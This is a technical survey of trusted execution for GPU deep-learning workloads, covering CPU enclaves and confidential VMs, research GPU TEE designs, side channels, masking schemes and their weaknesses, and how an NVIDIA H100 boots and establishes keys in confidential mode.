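# Trusted execution on GPUs for deep learning, and what the traffic between CPU and GPU still reveals

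## Why a CPU enclave does not protect a GPU job

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, so that even the operating system and the machine's owner cannot read or alter the code and data inside. Encryption already protects data on a disk or a network, and TEEs protect data while it is in use. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) defines confidential computing, the industry's name for the field, as computation inside a hardware-based TEE whose identity can be verified.

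Chipmakers first built TEEs into CPUs, but deep learning does most of its arithmetic on GPUs, which are separate devices with their own processors, memory and firmware. A customer who rents a GPU machine and runs the program in a CPU TEE protects only the part of the job that prepares the data and collects the answer. The model and the data still go to the GPU unprotected.

### One request on an ordinary machine

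Suppose a clinic rents a virtual machine with a GPU, loads ResNet-50 (a widely used neural network for recognising images) onto it, and sends it a photograph of a patient's skin. The setup has no trusted execution environment (TEE) yet. The possible adversary is the host, meaning the physical machine's operating system, its hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines) and the people who administer them.

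Before the GPU processes the first photograph, the application sets up the GPU through a programming interface such as NVIDIA's CUDA. Each request it makes is a GPU API call. The first calls create a context, which is the GPU memory, queues and other state that belong to the application. The driver, the system software that manages the GPU, allocates the memory and writes the page tables that determine which addresses the context can access. A runtime library then copies in the network's weights and its GPU kernels, which are programs that run on the GPU and are unrelated to an operating system's kernel. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018), an early design for a TEE on the GPU itself, describes this process and where it is open to attack. Whoever controls the driver can copy the model at this point, or map the application's GPU memory into a context of their own.

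Running the driver inside the clinic's virtual machine helps little, because a conventional hypervisor can read and write all of a guest's memory and registers (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*). The photograph arrives encrypted over the network, but the host can read it as soon as the application decrypts it, before the GPU receives it.

Next the application calls the runtime to copy the photograph to the GPU. The runtime turns the call into a group of commands and writes them to the command queue, an area of memory the CPU uses to send work to the GPU. It records the group's position and length in a ring buffer, then updates a register on the GPU to signal new work. The GPU's command processor fetches the commands and updates a second register to mark them as fetched.

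Writing to that register uses memory-mapped I/O (MMIO). The hardware reserves ranges of physical addresses and redirects any load or store in those ranges to a device, so a program can control the GPU by storing a number at an address. GPUs expose control registers, command queues and some of their own memory this way. *Telekine* (Hunt, Jia and colleagues, 2020) notes that any software with a mapping to these addresses may be able to control the GPU or reach its memory, and that privileged software creates the mappings. It also notes that a program which allocates all its GPU memory in advance can do the rest of its work using only commands to copy data and launch kernels. At this stage the host can read the kernel the clinic is about to run and its parameters, and it can substitute others.

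The photograph itself moves by direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read or write the computer's memory without involving the CPU. ResNet-50 usually takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or about 600 kilobytes at four bytes per value. The runtime places the image in a DMA buffer, and the GPU's copy engine copies it across PCIe, the link between the GPU and the CPU. The host can read or alter the buffer. It also controls how PCIe routes packets, and according to Hunt and colleagues, privileged software can install pseudo-devices that sniff the traffic.

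When the network runs, each layer corresponds roughly to one GPU kernel, although the mapping is often messier. Every launch command gives the address of the kernel's code, its parameters and the number of threads to start. When a kernel finishes, the GPU signals the CPU with an interrupt. The host could read the intermediate values by launching its own kernel against the same memory, or read GPU memory directly over MMIO. Even if it does neither, the host can record when each kernel starts and finishes.

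A network trained on the usual 1,000 image classes outputs 1,000 scores, which take up around 4 kilobytes. The copy engine writes them to the DMA buffer, where the host can read or replace the result, such as a patient's skin diagnosis.

### What a CPU TEE protects

AMD's SEV-SNP is a good example of what the CPU can do against such a host, because it was designed to withstand a hostile hypervisor. Asad and colleagues describe three guarantees it provides.

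The first is confidentiality. A security processor on the CPU chip generates a separate key for each virtual machine and never releases it. The memory controller encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips, so a hypervisor that reads those chips gets ciphertext. The processor also encrypts the guest's registers whenever control passes to the hypervisor.

If memory is only encrypted, a hypervisor can still give the guest an old copy of a page or swap two pages, because neither requires breaking the cipher. To prevent this, SEV-SNP keeps a table of which guest owns each page, checks it on every relevant memory access, and raises a fault on a mismatch.

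The remaining guarantee is attestation. The security processor computes a hash of the software that the virtual machine starts with, and signs a report containing the hash with a key that traces back to fuses set in the factory. The clinic can check the signature and compare the hash with the one it expects before it sends any photographs. Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe, so a virtual machine with a backdoor still gets a valid report.

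CPU TEEs are either enclaves or confidential virtual machines (CVMs). An enclave, as in Intel SGX, holds one program or part of one. The processor keeps the enclave's code and data in a reserved region of memory and blocks all other software, including the operating system, from reading it. A CVM, as in AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX, holds a whole virtual machine with its guest operating system and drivers. Wang and Oswald (2024) note in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* that a developer has to split an application into trusted and untrusted parts to use an enclave, while a CVM runs existing software without extensive changes. However, a CVM requires the customer to trust far more code, because the entire guest operating system, including any bugs, is inside the TEE.

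Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reported in October 2026 that Intel will drop SGX enclaves after its next generation of server processors and concentrate on TDX, its technology for CVMs, while supporting existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. Anyone designing a system now should probably plan around CVMs.

None of these guarantees is absolute, and SEV-SNP in particular had serious failures in 2026. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that left critical memory protections uninitialised, so that a malicious hypervisor could read and modify a CVM's memory or forge its attestation reports. *SKYFALL* reports extracting the state of SEV-SNP guests through data left in the processor's cache. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) notes that the CVM holds the sensitive data before it goes to the GPU and has full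 privileges to configure the device, so an attacker who breaks the CVM has effectively broken the GPU's protection too.

### Where the protection ends

Even a flawless CPU TEE would leave the clinic's photograph exposed, because its protection ends at the processor package. SEV-SNP's trust boundary includes the CPU chip but excludes the memory chips, the memory bus and every device on PCIe. Memory can safely sit outside the boundary because it only has to store ciphertext, which the CPU decrypts when it reads it back.

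A device that the CPU does not trust cannot use DMA to access a CVM's private memory, so CVMs pass data through a staging buffer (or bounce buffer), an area of unprotected memory that they share with the host. In the usual procedure, as Gu and colleagues describe it, the CVM encrypts the data inside its private memory and copies the ciphertext to the staging buffer, and the device fetches it from there. The encryption is typically TLS, the protocol that also secures web traffic, for a network card, and a disk-encryption scheme such as LUKS for a disk. This works well because neither device needs to process the unencrypted data.

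A GPU has to multiply the pixels by the weights, so it needs both in its memory as plaintext. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on ciphertext, but Wang and Oswald judge it impractical for many GPU workloads because of the overhead. With an ordinary GPU, the CVM must either put the plain photograph in the staging buffer, where the host can read it, or send ciphertext and have a GPU kernel decrypt it, which puts the key and the decrypted photograph in GPU memory that the host can reach.

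An enclave and a CVM both leave the GPU and its link to the CPU exposed. With an enclave, the GPU driver normally stays outside, under the host's control. A CVM brings the driver inside, which protects the driver's own memory. In an example from Volos and colleagues, a program multiplies two matrices on a GPU, and an attacker with privileged access to the server can easily recover the inputs and the result, even if the program runs in a CPU enclave. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) warns that an untrusted hypervisor can leak transfers between CPU and GPU when the GPU's confidential mode is off. The GPU therefore needs its own isolation and an encrypted channel to the CPU TEE, and designs differ mainly in how they provide these.

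### The adversary

Wang and Oswald find that essentially all of those designs assume an adversary who controls the whole software stack, from the hypervisor to the device drivers, and who can watch the traffic on PCIe. Besides reading memory, such an adversary can pause and resume a virtual machine at will, decide when interrupts arrive, and control the devices presented to the guest. Gu and colleagues add that an adversary attacking GPU Confidential Computing (GPU-CC), the commercial GPU TEE that NVIDIA introduced with its H100, may try to replace the GPU's firmware, reassign the GPU to another CVM, or pull it out of its slot.

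Volos and colleagues count the guest operating system among the things the adversary controls, and trust only the application and the GPU runtime inside a CPU TEE. A CVM, by contrast, protects everything inside the virtual machine, so the guest operating system is trusted.

Trusted execution does not usually protect against denial of service. The host can refuse to run a job or cut the power, and encryption cannot prevent either. A customer who needs the service to stay up has to ensure that in another way, such as by using a second provider.

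Systems differ in which physical attacks they consider. Graviton's adversary can tap the memory bus and the PCIe bus but cannot open the CPU or GPU package. Hunt and colleagues assume that the adversary cannot compromise the GPU package, and they leave out physical side channels such as temperature and power draw. SEV-SNP's threat model excludes taps on the memory bus. As Asad and colleagues put it, the customer trusts the cloud company as the keeper of the hardware but distrusts it as the operator of the hypervisor. This position is slightly odd but defensible, because an attack that needs someone at the server with special equipment is much harder to carry out on a large scale than one that needs only a password.

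*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, cheap device that sits on the memory bus and drops writes, so that the processor reads old data as if it were new. The memory encryption in TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX cannot detect this, because it does not check that data is current. *DDRop* also uses the device to forge attestation reports on TDX. Chipmakers had already seen passive taps on the same kind of memory, and Intel's announcement about one of them, *TEE.fail* (2025), kept such attacks out of scope. For a reader worried about a hostile data centre rather than hostile software, the treatment of physical attacks is the first part of a system's threat model to check.

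### Reading, altering and inferring

The host in the clinic's example could read the photograph, the weights or the scores. Encryption prevents this as long as the host never gets the key. The host could also alter the data or the commands, for instance by replaying an old photograph in place of a new one. The receiver can detect this by checking a message authentication code, which is a short tag that only a holder of the key can compute, together with a counter that shows whether messages are missing, repeated or out of order.

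The third harm is inference through a side channel, an observable effect of a computation that reveals secrets without anyone reading them. Even if every command and byte on the link is encrypted and authenticated, the host can still count the messages, measure their lengths and time the gaps between them. If any of these depend on the photograph, they reveal information about it. Hunt and colleagues showed that this is a practical concern by classifying encrypted images using only the timing of GPU kernels.

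Most of the systems above offer no guarantees against side channels, so they can meet all their stated guarantees and still leak information. Volos and colleagues put side channels outside Graviton's scope but call them a serious concern. SEV-SNP's threat model also excludes them, although AMD has added defences against several specific attacks.

The property that rules out a side channel is data-obliviousness. A computation is data-oblivious if its observable behaviour does not depend on the secret data, where "observable" covers whatever the adversary can see: timing, memory accesses, the sizes of DMA transfers. Here are two ways for the clinic's program to send the GPU the interesting part of a photograph:

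```
if lesion_found(photo): copy_to_gpu(crop(photo))
copy_to_gpu(pad_to_1MB(crop_or_blank(photo)))
```

Assume that both lines encrypt what they send. With the first, the host sees a copy only if the photograph shows a lesion, and the copy's length reveals roughly how large the lesion is. The second always sends one megabyte, padding a small crop and sending a blank if there is nothing to crop, so neither the number of copies nor their length depends on the photograph. It is data-oblivious only if the timing of the copy is also independent of the photograph. If the program takes longer to crop a lesion than to produce a blank, the host can tell the two apart by timing the copy.

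Making a whole application data-oblivious is difficult and often makes it run slowly. Hunt and colleagues cite Opaque, a data-oblivious analytics system that slows its workloads by a factor of 1.6 to 46.

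## Choosing how to extend trust to the GPU

On an ordinary machine, the GPU driver controls which programs can access which parts of the GPU's memory, and the host controls the driver. A GPU TEE must take this access control away from the host. Researchers have tried moving it into the GPU itself, the CPU, a separate controller, and a thin layer of software beneath the driver. Others leave the GPU unprotected and send it only disguised numbers.

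The clinic can't use a design that needs a new chip until someone makes the chip. Whatever takes over the driver's job also joins the trusted computing base (TCB), the set of components whose failure would undo the protection. Wang and Oswald note that a smaller TCB usually has fewer places for bugs, but they consider it unreasonable to rank two designs by TCB size alone.

### Changing the GPU

Graviton changes the GPU's PCIe controller and its command processor, which fetches work from the command queue. Volos and colleagues left the cores, the memory controller and the address-translation hardware unchanged because these determine how fast a GPU runs. Encrypting and integrity-checking GPU memory would use up capacity and bandwidth, and extra checks during address translation would leave many cores idle. Graviton can leave GPU memory unencrypted because server GPUs hold their memory inside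 the GPU package, which the adversary in its threat model cannot open.

The design protects a secure context, which is a set of GPU memory, command queues and registers tied to a cryptographic key. The clinic's GPU runtime, running in a CPU TEE, would set one up as follows:

1. The runtime asks the command processor for a new command queue and sends it a public key. The matching private key never leaves the CPU TEE.
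2. The command processor generates a fresh symmetric key for the queue, encrypts it with the public key, and returns it in a report signed with the GPU's attestation key. The report also gives the firmware version and shows whether debugging is on.
3. The runtime checks the signature, checks that the report refers to its own public key, and decrypts the symmetric key.
4. From then on, the runtime encrypts and authenticates every command with that key and a counter.

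The driver carries all these messages but cannot read the symmetric key. It still controls where each object goes in GPU memory, but it can no longer write the page tables for secure contexts and must request those writes from the command processor.

Graviton divides GPU memory into three regions. The host can read and write the unprotected region. Only the GPU's engines can reach the protected region, which holds the clinic's model, photographs and page tables. The hidden region belongs to the command processor, which stores keys there and a table recording which context owns each 4-kilobyte page. When the driver requests a page mapping, the command processor looks up the page's owner and rejects the request if the page belongs to another context. For a GPU with 6 gigabytes of memory, the table takes about 12 megabytes.

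To free a page, the driver needs an authorisation code that only the holder of the context's key can compute. A crashed program can't supply this code, so the driver may also destroy a whole context without one. The command processor then wipes the context's pages before anyone can reuse them. A malicious driver can therefore kill the clinic's job but gets no data from it.

The command processor decrypts commands but not bulk data such as photographs. For those, the runtime first loads a decryption program onto the GPU as an ordinary GPU kernel. The kernel isn't secret, but the host might tamper with it, so the runtime requests a keyed hash of the received code from the command processor. To send a photograph, the runtime encrypts it inside the CPU TEE with a fresh key and leaves the ciphertext in ordinary memory. The GPU's copy engine moves the ciphertext into protected memory. The runtime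 then launches the decryption kernel, passing the key and the expected authentication tag inside an encrypted command. The kernel checks the tag and overwrites the ciphertext with the photograph. Because bulk encryption and decryption run in software, the runtime can switch ciphers without new hardware.

No GPU had the modified command processor, so Volos and colleagues emulated it on an NVIDIA GTX Titan Black. They replaced each new command with a sequence of existing ones that interrupted the CPU, and the interrupt handler did what the command processor would have done. The emulation overstates some of the overhead, since every access to the page tables has to cross PCIe. It also omits the overhead of SGX, because they did not run the application in an enclave.

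Volos and colleagues report overheads of 17% to 33%, but the lower figure assumes a hardware decryption engine that did not exist. It is for a small image classifier, which ran 53% slower in training and 57% slower in testing under emulation. Most of the slowdown came from authenticating launch commands, which the emulator decrypted in software at about 3 microseconds each. They estimated that the hardware engine would take about 30 nanoseconds per command and reduce the overall overhead to 17%. A network trained on handwritten digits was 33% slower, partly because it spent more of its time on secure copies. Copying 64 megabytes securely took 177 milliseconds, compared with 11 for an unprotected copy.

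Graviton treats side channels as out of scope, and it leaves an obvious one open. The runtime sends a separate encrypted message for each kernel launch, so the host can time the launches. Hunt and colleagues built Telekine on Graviton to address that leak. NVIDIA's commercial product, GPU-CC, also puts the protection in the GPU.

### Changing the CPU side

*Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang et al., 2019) leaves the GPU unmodified and changes the CPU and the PCIe root complex, which routes traffic between the CPU and its devices. The design, HIX, moves the critical parts of the GPU driver out of the operating system and into a dedicated GPU enclave. No other software can then send commands to the GPU.

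In HIX, the CPU enforces an enclave's exclusive access to the GPU when it translates addresses. HIX adds instructions that record which enclave owns the GPU and which memory-mapped addresses lead to it. Before the CPU accepts a translation to one of these addresses, it checks that the running program is the owner and that both the virtual and the physical address match the record. To stop the host from redirecting these addresses, the root complex discards writes to the PCIe routing registers once the GPU enclave exists.

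Before accepting work, the GPU enclave checks the GPU's BIOS and resets the device to remove any malicious code. If the host kills the GPU enclave, the hardware keeps the GPU locked until someone shuts the machine down and boots it again. This prevents anyone from reading the leftover data, but it also makes the GPU unusable until then.

The clinic's program would run in a second enclave. The two enclaves verify each other and agree on a key with the GPU. The program encrypts the photograph and puts it in shared memory. The GPU enclave then instructs the GPU to fetch the ciphertext and decrypt it. Because all three hold the same key, the GPU enclave does not have to decrypt and re-encrypt the photograph.

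HIX protects commands through access control in the CPU, which stops attacks from software but not from a device on the PCIe link that injects its own packets. An attacker with physical access to the GPU's memory can also read the data there, because it is in plaintext. Jang and colleagues put both attacks out of scope because HIX uses an unmodified GPU, and they exclude side channels as well. Of the later designs that Wang and Oswald review, LITE protects data in GPU memory most fully. It keeps data encrypted in both the GPU's memory and its caches, and decrypts it in the registers for use.

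Jang and colleagues emulated the CPU changes in a virtual machine connected to a real NVIDIA GTX 580. On the Rodinia suite of GPU benchmarks, HIX was 26.8% slower on average than the same driver without protection, but the slowdown varied widely. A path-finding program that copied in 256 megabytes took 154% longer, while Gaussian elimination took about the same time with or without protection.

The slowdown under HIX depends on how much arithmetic a job does on the data it moves. In the matrix tests, adding two large matrices took more than twice as long under HIX, but multiplying two matrices with 11,264 rows each took only 6.34% longer. Both jobs move the same amount of data, but the multiplication does far more arithmetic on it. A network like ResNet-50 also does a lot of arithmetic on a 600-kilobyte photograph once its weights are loaded, so its slowdown would probably be closer to the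 multiplication's. The suite's own neural-network benchmark, an old-fashioned back-propagation program that copied in 117 megabytes, was 81.5% slower.

HIX extends SGX, which Intel is now dropping from its servers, so nobody is likely to build it as published.

### Adding a separate controller

*Enabling Rack-scale Confidential Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2020) presents HETEE, a system that works without changing any chips. It adds a device to a rack of servers. The GPUs sit behind a programmable PCIe switch, and a security controller reconfigures the switch to connect each GPU either to an ordinary server or to a secure enclave. Once the switch disconnects a GPU from the host, the host can't send anything to that GPU.

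HETEE runs the GPU driver and the AI software on small servers inside the device, so the controller needs only a thin layer of software. The controller verifies each enclave when it starts. When the enclave finishes, HETEE restores the enclave's server and GPUs to a clean state.

An earlier version of the design ran the driver on the controller. The clinic would encrypt its program as well as its photographs and place both in a queue, and the host would forward them without being able to read them. The controller would decrypt the program, run it next to the GPU, and return an encrypted result. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2019) describes this version in more detail.

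This arrangement hides much from the host because the program that issues the GPU API calls runs inside the device. Zhu and colleagues say the host sees only the intervals between uploads and the total time a task takes. That total can still depend on the photograph. Of the designs in this section, this is the most serious attempt to limit side channels, but they left a thorough analysis of the leaks to future work.

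GPUs move between secure and ordinary use, so the controller has to clean them at each switch. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which four out of five cleanup methods left sensitive data in GPU memory. In their own tests on an NVIDIA TITAN X, the standard reset call took 71 milliseconds but freed only the current process's resources. Turning the power off cleared everything but took minutes. A hand-written program wiped the 12 gigabytes of main GPU memory in 44 milliseconds. They chose to combine such programs with the standard calls, which clears most of the state they knew about. They say a more thorough cleanup needs the GPU makers' help.

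Data travels in plaintext between the controller and the GPU, so someone who opened the device could read it with a logic analyser. HETEE therefore depends on a sealed case, which *T-Edge* (2024) describes as a tamper-resistant chassis that detects and responds to intrusions. The clinic has to trust that chassis, the controller and everyone who built them.

On real hardware, the 2020 version lost at most 2.17% of throughput for inference and 0.95% for training on ResNet152, a deeper relative of the clinic's network. These losses are small, but throughput doesn't measure how long a single inference takes. In the partial prototype from 2019, a single inference took 121.4% longer on average, partly because of copying steps that a finished device would avoid. The two versions ran on different hardware, so the later one may well be faster, but a clinic that sends one photograph at a time should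 ask about latency first.

### Using software on existing hardware

HETEE still needs a provider to buy new equipment. Two designs from 2023 aim to do the job with software alone.

Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Honeycomb*, check each GPU kernel before it runs, to prove that it cannot touch memory outside its own area. One of their examples is a kernel that fills a region of memory with a value. It runs 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread writes one four-byte number to this address:

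```
address = base + 4 × (256 × block + thread)
```

The block number is at most 127 and the thread number at most 255, so the largest possible offset is 4 × 32,767 = 131,068 bytes. If `base` lies at least 131,072 bytes below the end of the program's private memory, no thread can write past the end. Honeycomb's validator works out formulas like this from the machine code, so the customer does not have to trust the compiler. The condition on `base` becomes a precondition, which Honeycomb checks every time the program launches the kernel.

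The method suits neural networks because most of their kernels, such as matrix multiplications, access memory in regular patterns. It fails when an address depends on a value stored in memory, as in `a[b[i]]`, so the developer must add a check that runs with the kernel. BERT, a language model, needed no checks. A program that trains a small GPT model needed 44 checks and 1,529 preconditions, though Mai and colleagues wrote a script to generate preconditions.

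Validating kernels isn't enough, because a malicious driver could still map one customer's memory into another customer's program. Honeycomb therefore adds two security monitors. One runs inside the customer's CVM, beneath the guest operating system, and launches only validated kernels. The other runs beneath the GPU driver in a separate virtual machine and tracks who owns each page of GPU memory, much as Graviton's command processor does. The trusted software has about 83,000 lines of code, one-eighteenth as many as a Linux system with AMD's driver. While building the second monitor, Mai and colleagues found five security-relevant bugs in that driver, which supports the decision not to trust it.

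On an AMD RX 6900 XT, Honeycomb slowed BERT by 2% and did not slow training of the GPT model. Workloads with many small transfers slowed down much more. One graph-search benchmark passed 400 bytes back and forth 108,000 times, and encrypting those transfers alone slowed it by 42%. Launching an empty kernel took 25 microseconds instead of 13.

The tests did not cover Honeycomb's full design. The virtual machine that held the GPU ran without SEV-SNP, because passing the GPU into it caused complications. Honeycomb needs a trusted path from its monitor to the GPU, which requires either a secure I/O bus such as AMD's SEV-TIO, or a boot procedure that adds the machine's BIOS to the TCB and relies on tamper detection against physical attacks. Mai and colleagues leave side channels to other work.

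*Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor* (Wu, Tian and Kim, 2023) presents GEVisor, a hypervisor of about 3,800 lines of code that runs beneath the host's operating system. The clinic's program runs in an SGX enclave. GEVisor controls an extra layer of address translation in the CPU and uses it to block everything except the enclave from the DMA buffers and the addresses that control the GPU. It withdraws access from a CPU core as soon as the enclave stops running there, so that other software can't use that core to read the buffers.

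Unlike Graviton and HIX, GEVisor doesn't encrypt data on its way to the GPU. Wu and colleagues accept this weaker protection in return for speed. One reason they exclude physical attacks from their threat model is that anyone who can tap PCIe can read the data. They also assume that the provider cooperates, which is reasonable because the provider has to agree to start GEVisor underneath its own software.

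GEVisor is small enough to verify formally. Wu and colleagues used two verification tools, one for the design and one for the code, to prove that what an outsider sees of the enclave's GPU traffic does not depend on the secret data. The proof gives stronger assurance than testing can, but it does not cover side channels, which the threat model excludes. On a real SGX processor and an NVIDIA Pascal GPU, the average overhead was 13.1% for deep learning and 18% for general GPU benchmarks. Like HIX, GEVisor depends on SGX.

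### Sending masked work to an ordinary GPU

A neural network alternates between linear steps, mostly multiplications by a weight matrix, and non-linear steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The linear steps take most of the time. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and adding the results, so an enclave can add random noise to its data, let an untrusted GPU do the multiplication, and subtract the effect of the noise afterwards.

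*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) keeps the non-linear steps in an SGX enclave and sends every linear step to an ordinary GPU.

Here is one such step with small numbers. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means that only the remainder after division by 101 counts. The enclave wants to multiply its secret data x by the weights W:

```
x = (3, 5)        W = | 2  1 |        xW = (26, 18)
                      | 4  3 |
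```

It picks a random mask r = (60, 99) and sends the GPU the sum x + r. This is (63, 104), or (63, 3) modulo 101. The GPU multiplies:

```
(63, 3) W = (138, 72) = (37, 72)   modulo 101
```

The enclave already has the effect of the mask, rW = (516, 357), which is (11, 54) modulo 101. It subtracts this from the GPU's result and gets (37 − 11, 72 − 54) = (26, 18), the correct product.

The message (63, 3) reveals nothing about x to the GPU, because for every possible x, exactly one mask would have produced the same message. This holds only if the enclave picks the mask uniformly at random and never reuses it.

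The enclave must also detect wrong answers from the GPU, which it can do without repeating the multiplication. It chooses a secret random vector, say s = (7, 2), and computes Ws = (16, 34) in advance. Modulo 101, a correct answer multiplied by s must equal the masked input multiplied by Ws. Here, 37 × 7 + 72 × 2 = 403 and 63 × 16 + 3 × 34 = 1,110, and both leave a remainder of 100 when divided by 101. If the GPU returned (38, 72) instead, the first remainder would be 6 and the check would fail. A wrong answer passes the check with a probability of at most 1 in 101, and a larger modulus makes that probability negligible.

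Slalom raised throughput on VGG16, MobileNet and several ResNets by a factor of 4 to 11 with both masking and checking, and 6 to 20 with checking alone, compared with running the whole network inside the enclave. That baseline is very slow, so these figures do not mean that Slalom approaches the speed of an unprotected GPU. The data also has to cross between the enclave and the GPU at every linear layer.

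Slalom covers inference but not training, because training changes W at every step and makes the stored values of rW useless. It also protects the photograph but not the model, since the GPU receives the weights in plaintext. Zhu and colleagues (2019) object that splitting a network this way reduces accuracy, whereas HETEE runs the network unchanged.

The weak point is that computing rW takes as much work as computing xW, so an enclave that did it during a request would gain nothing from the GPU. Slalom computes rW ahead of time, with a fresh mask for each use. Some later systems, which mainly protect a company's model on a customer's device, instead store a small fixed set of masks and their products with W, and combine them in new random proportions for each request.

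In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) showed that this shortcut defeats the protection. If a system stores ten masks, all the noise it adds to the data is a combination of those ten, however random the proportions, so an observer can combine information from many requests to separate the noise from the data. They recovered the secrets that protect one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes, and their method also scaled to models with 405 billion parameters. A related attack bypassed the integrity checks in Soter and TSQP, which test the GPU with questions built from a fixed set of known answers.

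Their attacks work even if the TEE is perfect, so better enclave hardware would not prevent them. The remedy is to generate fresh noise, which brings back the overhead that reusing precomputed noise was meant to avoid. Anyone considering a masking system should check whether it ever reuses precomputed noise.

### The designs side by side

The overhead figures in this section cannot be used to rank the designs, because each team used different hardware, programs and baselines. Wang and Oswald consider a direct comparison difficult for the same reason. They also describe most GPU TEEs as experimental research, so the realistic choice for a customer renting a machine is usually between NVIDIA's GPU-CC and masking. The research designs are still useful for judging a commercial one, because they show what each kind of protection leaves out.

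| Design | What changes | What the customer must trust | Tested on | Side channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graviton | The GPU's command processor and PCIe controller | The CPU TEE, the GPU package and its firmware | Real NVIDIA GPU, with the new GPU features emulated | Excluded |
| HIX | CPU instructions, address translation and the PCIe root complex | SGX, the GPU enclave and its driver code, the GPU card and the physical link | Real NVIDIA GPU, with the CPU changes emulated | Excluded |
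| HETEE | A controller and PCIe switch added to the rack | The controller, the software inside the device and the sealed chassis | Real hardware | Reduced: in the 2019 design, the host sees total task time and upload intervals |
| Honeycomb | Software only, given SEV-SNP and a trusted path to the GPU | SEV-SNP, the validator, both monitors and the GPU package | Real AMD CPU and GPU, but without SEV-SNP for the GPU's virtual machine | Excluded |
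| GEVisor | A small hypervisor beneath the host | SGX, the hypervisor, the system firmware, the GPU and the physical link | Real Intel CPU and NVIDIA GPU | Excluded |
| Slalom | The program, which splits each network between enclave and GPU | The enclave; the GPU sees masked data but also the plain weights | Real SGX CPU and GPU | Not covered by masking, which hides values but not sizes or timing |

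## Starting and checking a confidential CPU and GPU

NVIDIA's GPU-CC extends a CVM to cover a GPU, so it requires a CVM to run. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), an NVIDIA white paper from the early-access period, lists Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture as the CPU technologies that can supply the CVM. Hopper is the GPU generation that includes the H100, and Blackwell is its successor.

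NVIDIA has published overviews of GPU-CC but keeps most of the firmware and part of the driver closed-source. Gu and colleagues, of IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed how an H100 starts up. They instrumented the open-source parts of the driver, intercepted calls from the closed parts, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. They had to infer the steps that happen entirely inside the GPU.

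Suppose the clinic has rented a CVM with one H100 attached. The host should have set the GPU to confidential mode, which the card can store and which takes effect at the next reset. The clinic doesn't yet know whether the host did this or whether the GPU is genuine.

### Signed firmware

A GPU has several small processors besides the cores that do the arithmetic. In GPU-CC, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware that comes after it. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and exchanges commands with the driver. The Secure Processor (SEC2) verifies and decrypts sensitive commands and wipes memory.

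Because the host can write new firmware to the card, the GPU runs only firmware with a valid signature. According to an NVIDIA engineer cited by Gu and colleagues, the FSP is checked before the GSP, and the GSP before SEC2. The FSP's own boot ROM checks the FSP's firmware, and on some machines a separate security chip checks it too.

The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, so NVIDIA can update it without changing the card. It starts in four steps:

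1. The driver, running in the CVM, places two signed programs in unprotected memory: a small loader and the GSP's main program.
2. The driver sends the FSP the loader's address, along with its hashes, public keys and signatures.
3. The FSP copies the loader, checks the signature, and lets the loader run.
4. The loader reserves GPU memory, copies the main program into it, checks that too, and starts the GSP.

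The host can alter both programs while they sit in unprotected memory, but the GPU checks the copy it is about to run and rejects it if it has been altered.

According to Nertney, NVIDIA's V100 authenticated its firmware, the later T4 also encrypted it, and the Ampere generation added an external chip that checks whether NVIDIA has revoked the firmware. A valid signature shows only that NVIDIA released the firmware at some point. Older signed versions may have known bugs, so the clinic still has to find out which version is running.

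### The session and its keys

The driver and the GSP then open a session using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating a device and agreeing on keys with it. The session gives the CVM and the GPU a shared master secret that the host doesn't have. They derive every other key from it. Gu and colleagues found 44 keys on the H100:

| GPU engine | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
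|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands and replies, with one key for each direction | 2 |
| GSP | Memory transfers, with one key for each direction | 2 |
| GSP | Notices of memory faults, with one key for each of two types | 2 |
| SEC2 | Work from applications and from the driver, each with one key for encrypting and one for signing | 4 |
| SEC2 | Commands to wipe memory, with one key for encrypting and one for signing | 2 |
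| Copy engines | Bulk data: eight engines, two directions, and separate keys for applications and the driver | 32 |

Separate keys for each direction prevent the host from taking a message that the CVM sent to the GPU and returning it to the CVM as the GPU's answer. The CVM verifies incoming messages with the key for GPU-to-CVM traffic, so it rejects the returned message, which was protected with the other key.

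Separate keys don't stop the host from replaying an old message in its original direction, so each channel also keeps a counter for each direction and uses it in the encryption. Suppose the clinic sends two photographs as messages 7 and 8, and the host replaces the second ciphertext with a copy of the first. The GPU's counter is at 8, so the authentication tag from message 7 doesn't match and the copy engine rejects the message.

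SEC2 can decrypt but cannot encrypt, so the host can read some of the signals that SEC2 sends back. Gu and colleagues don't know why NVIDIA built it that way.

### The firewall

The host normally reaches a GPU's control registers through a range of memory-mapped addresses called BAR0. Confidential mode turns on a firewall in the GPU that blocks most of this access.

Gu and colleagues measured the firewall with a program that read all 16 megabytes of BAR0 on an H100, four bytes at a time, or about 4.2 million reads in each mode. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a value, 80.25% returned an error, and the rest returned zero. In confidential mode, 0.02% returned a value, 0.19% returned an error, and 99.78% returned zero. The number of fields that returned a value fell from about 333,000 in ordinary mode to 1,042 in confidential mode.

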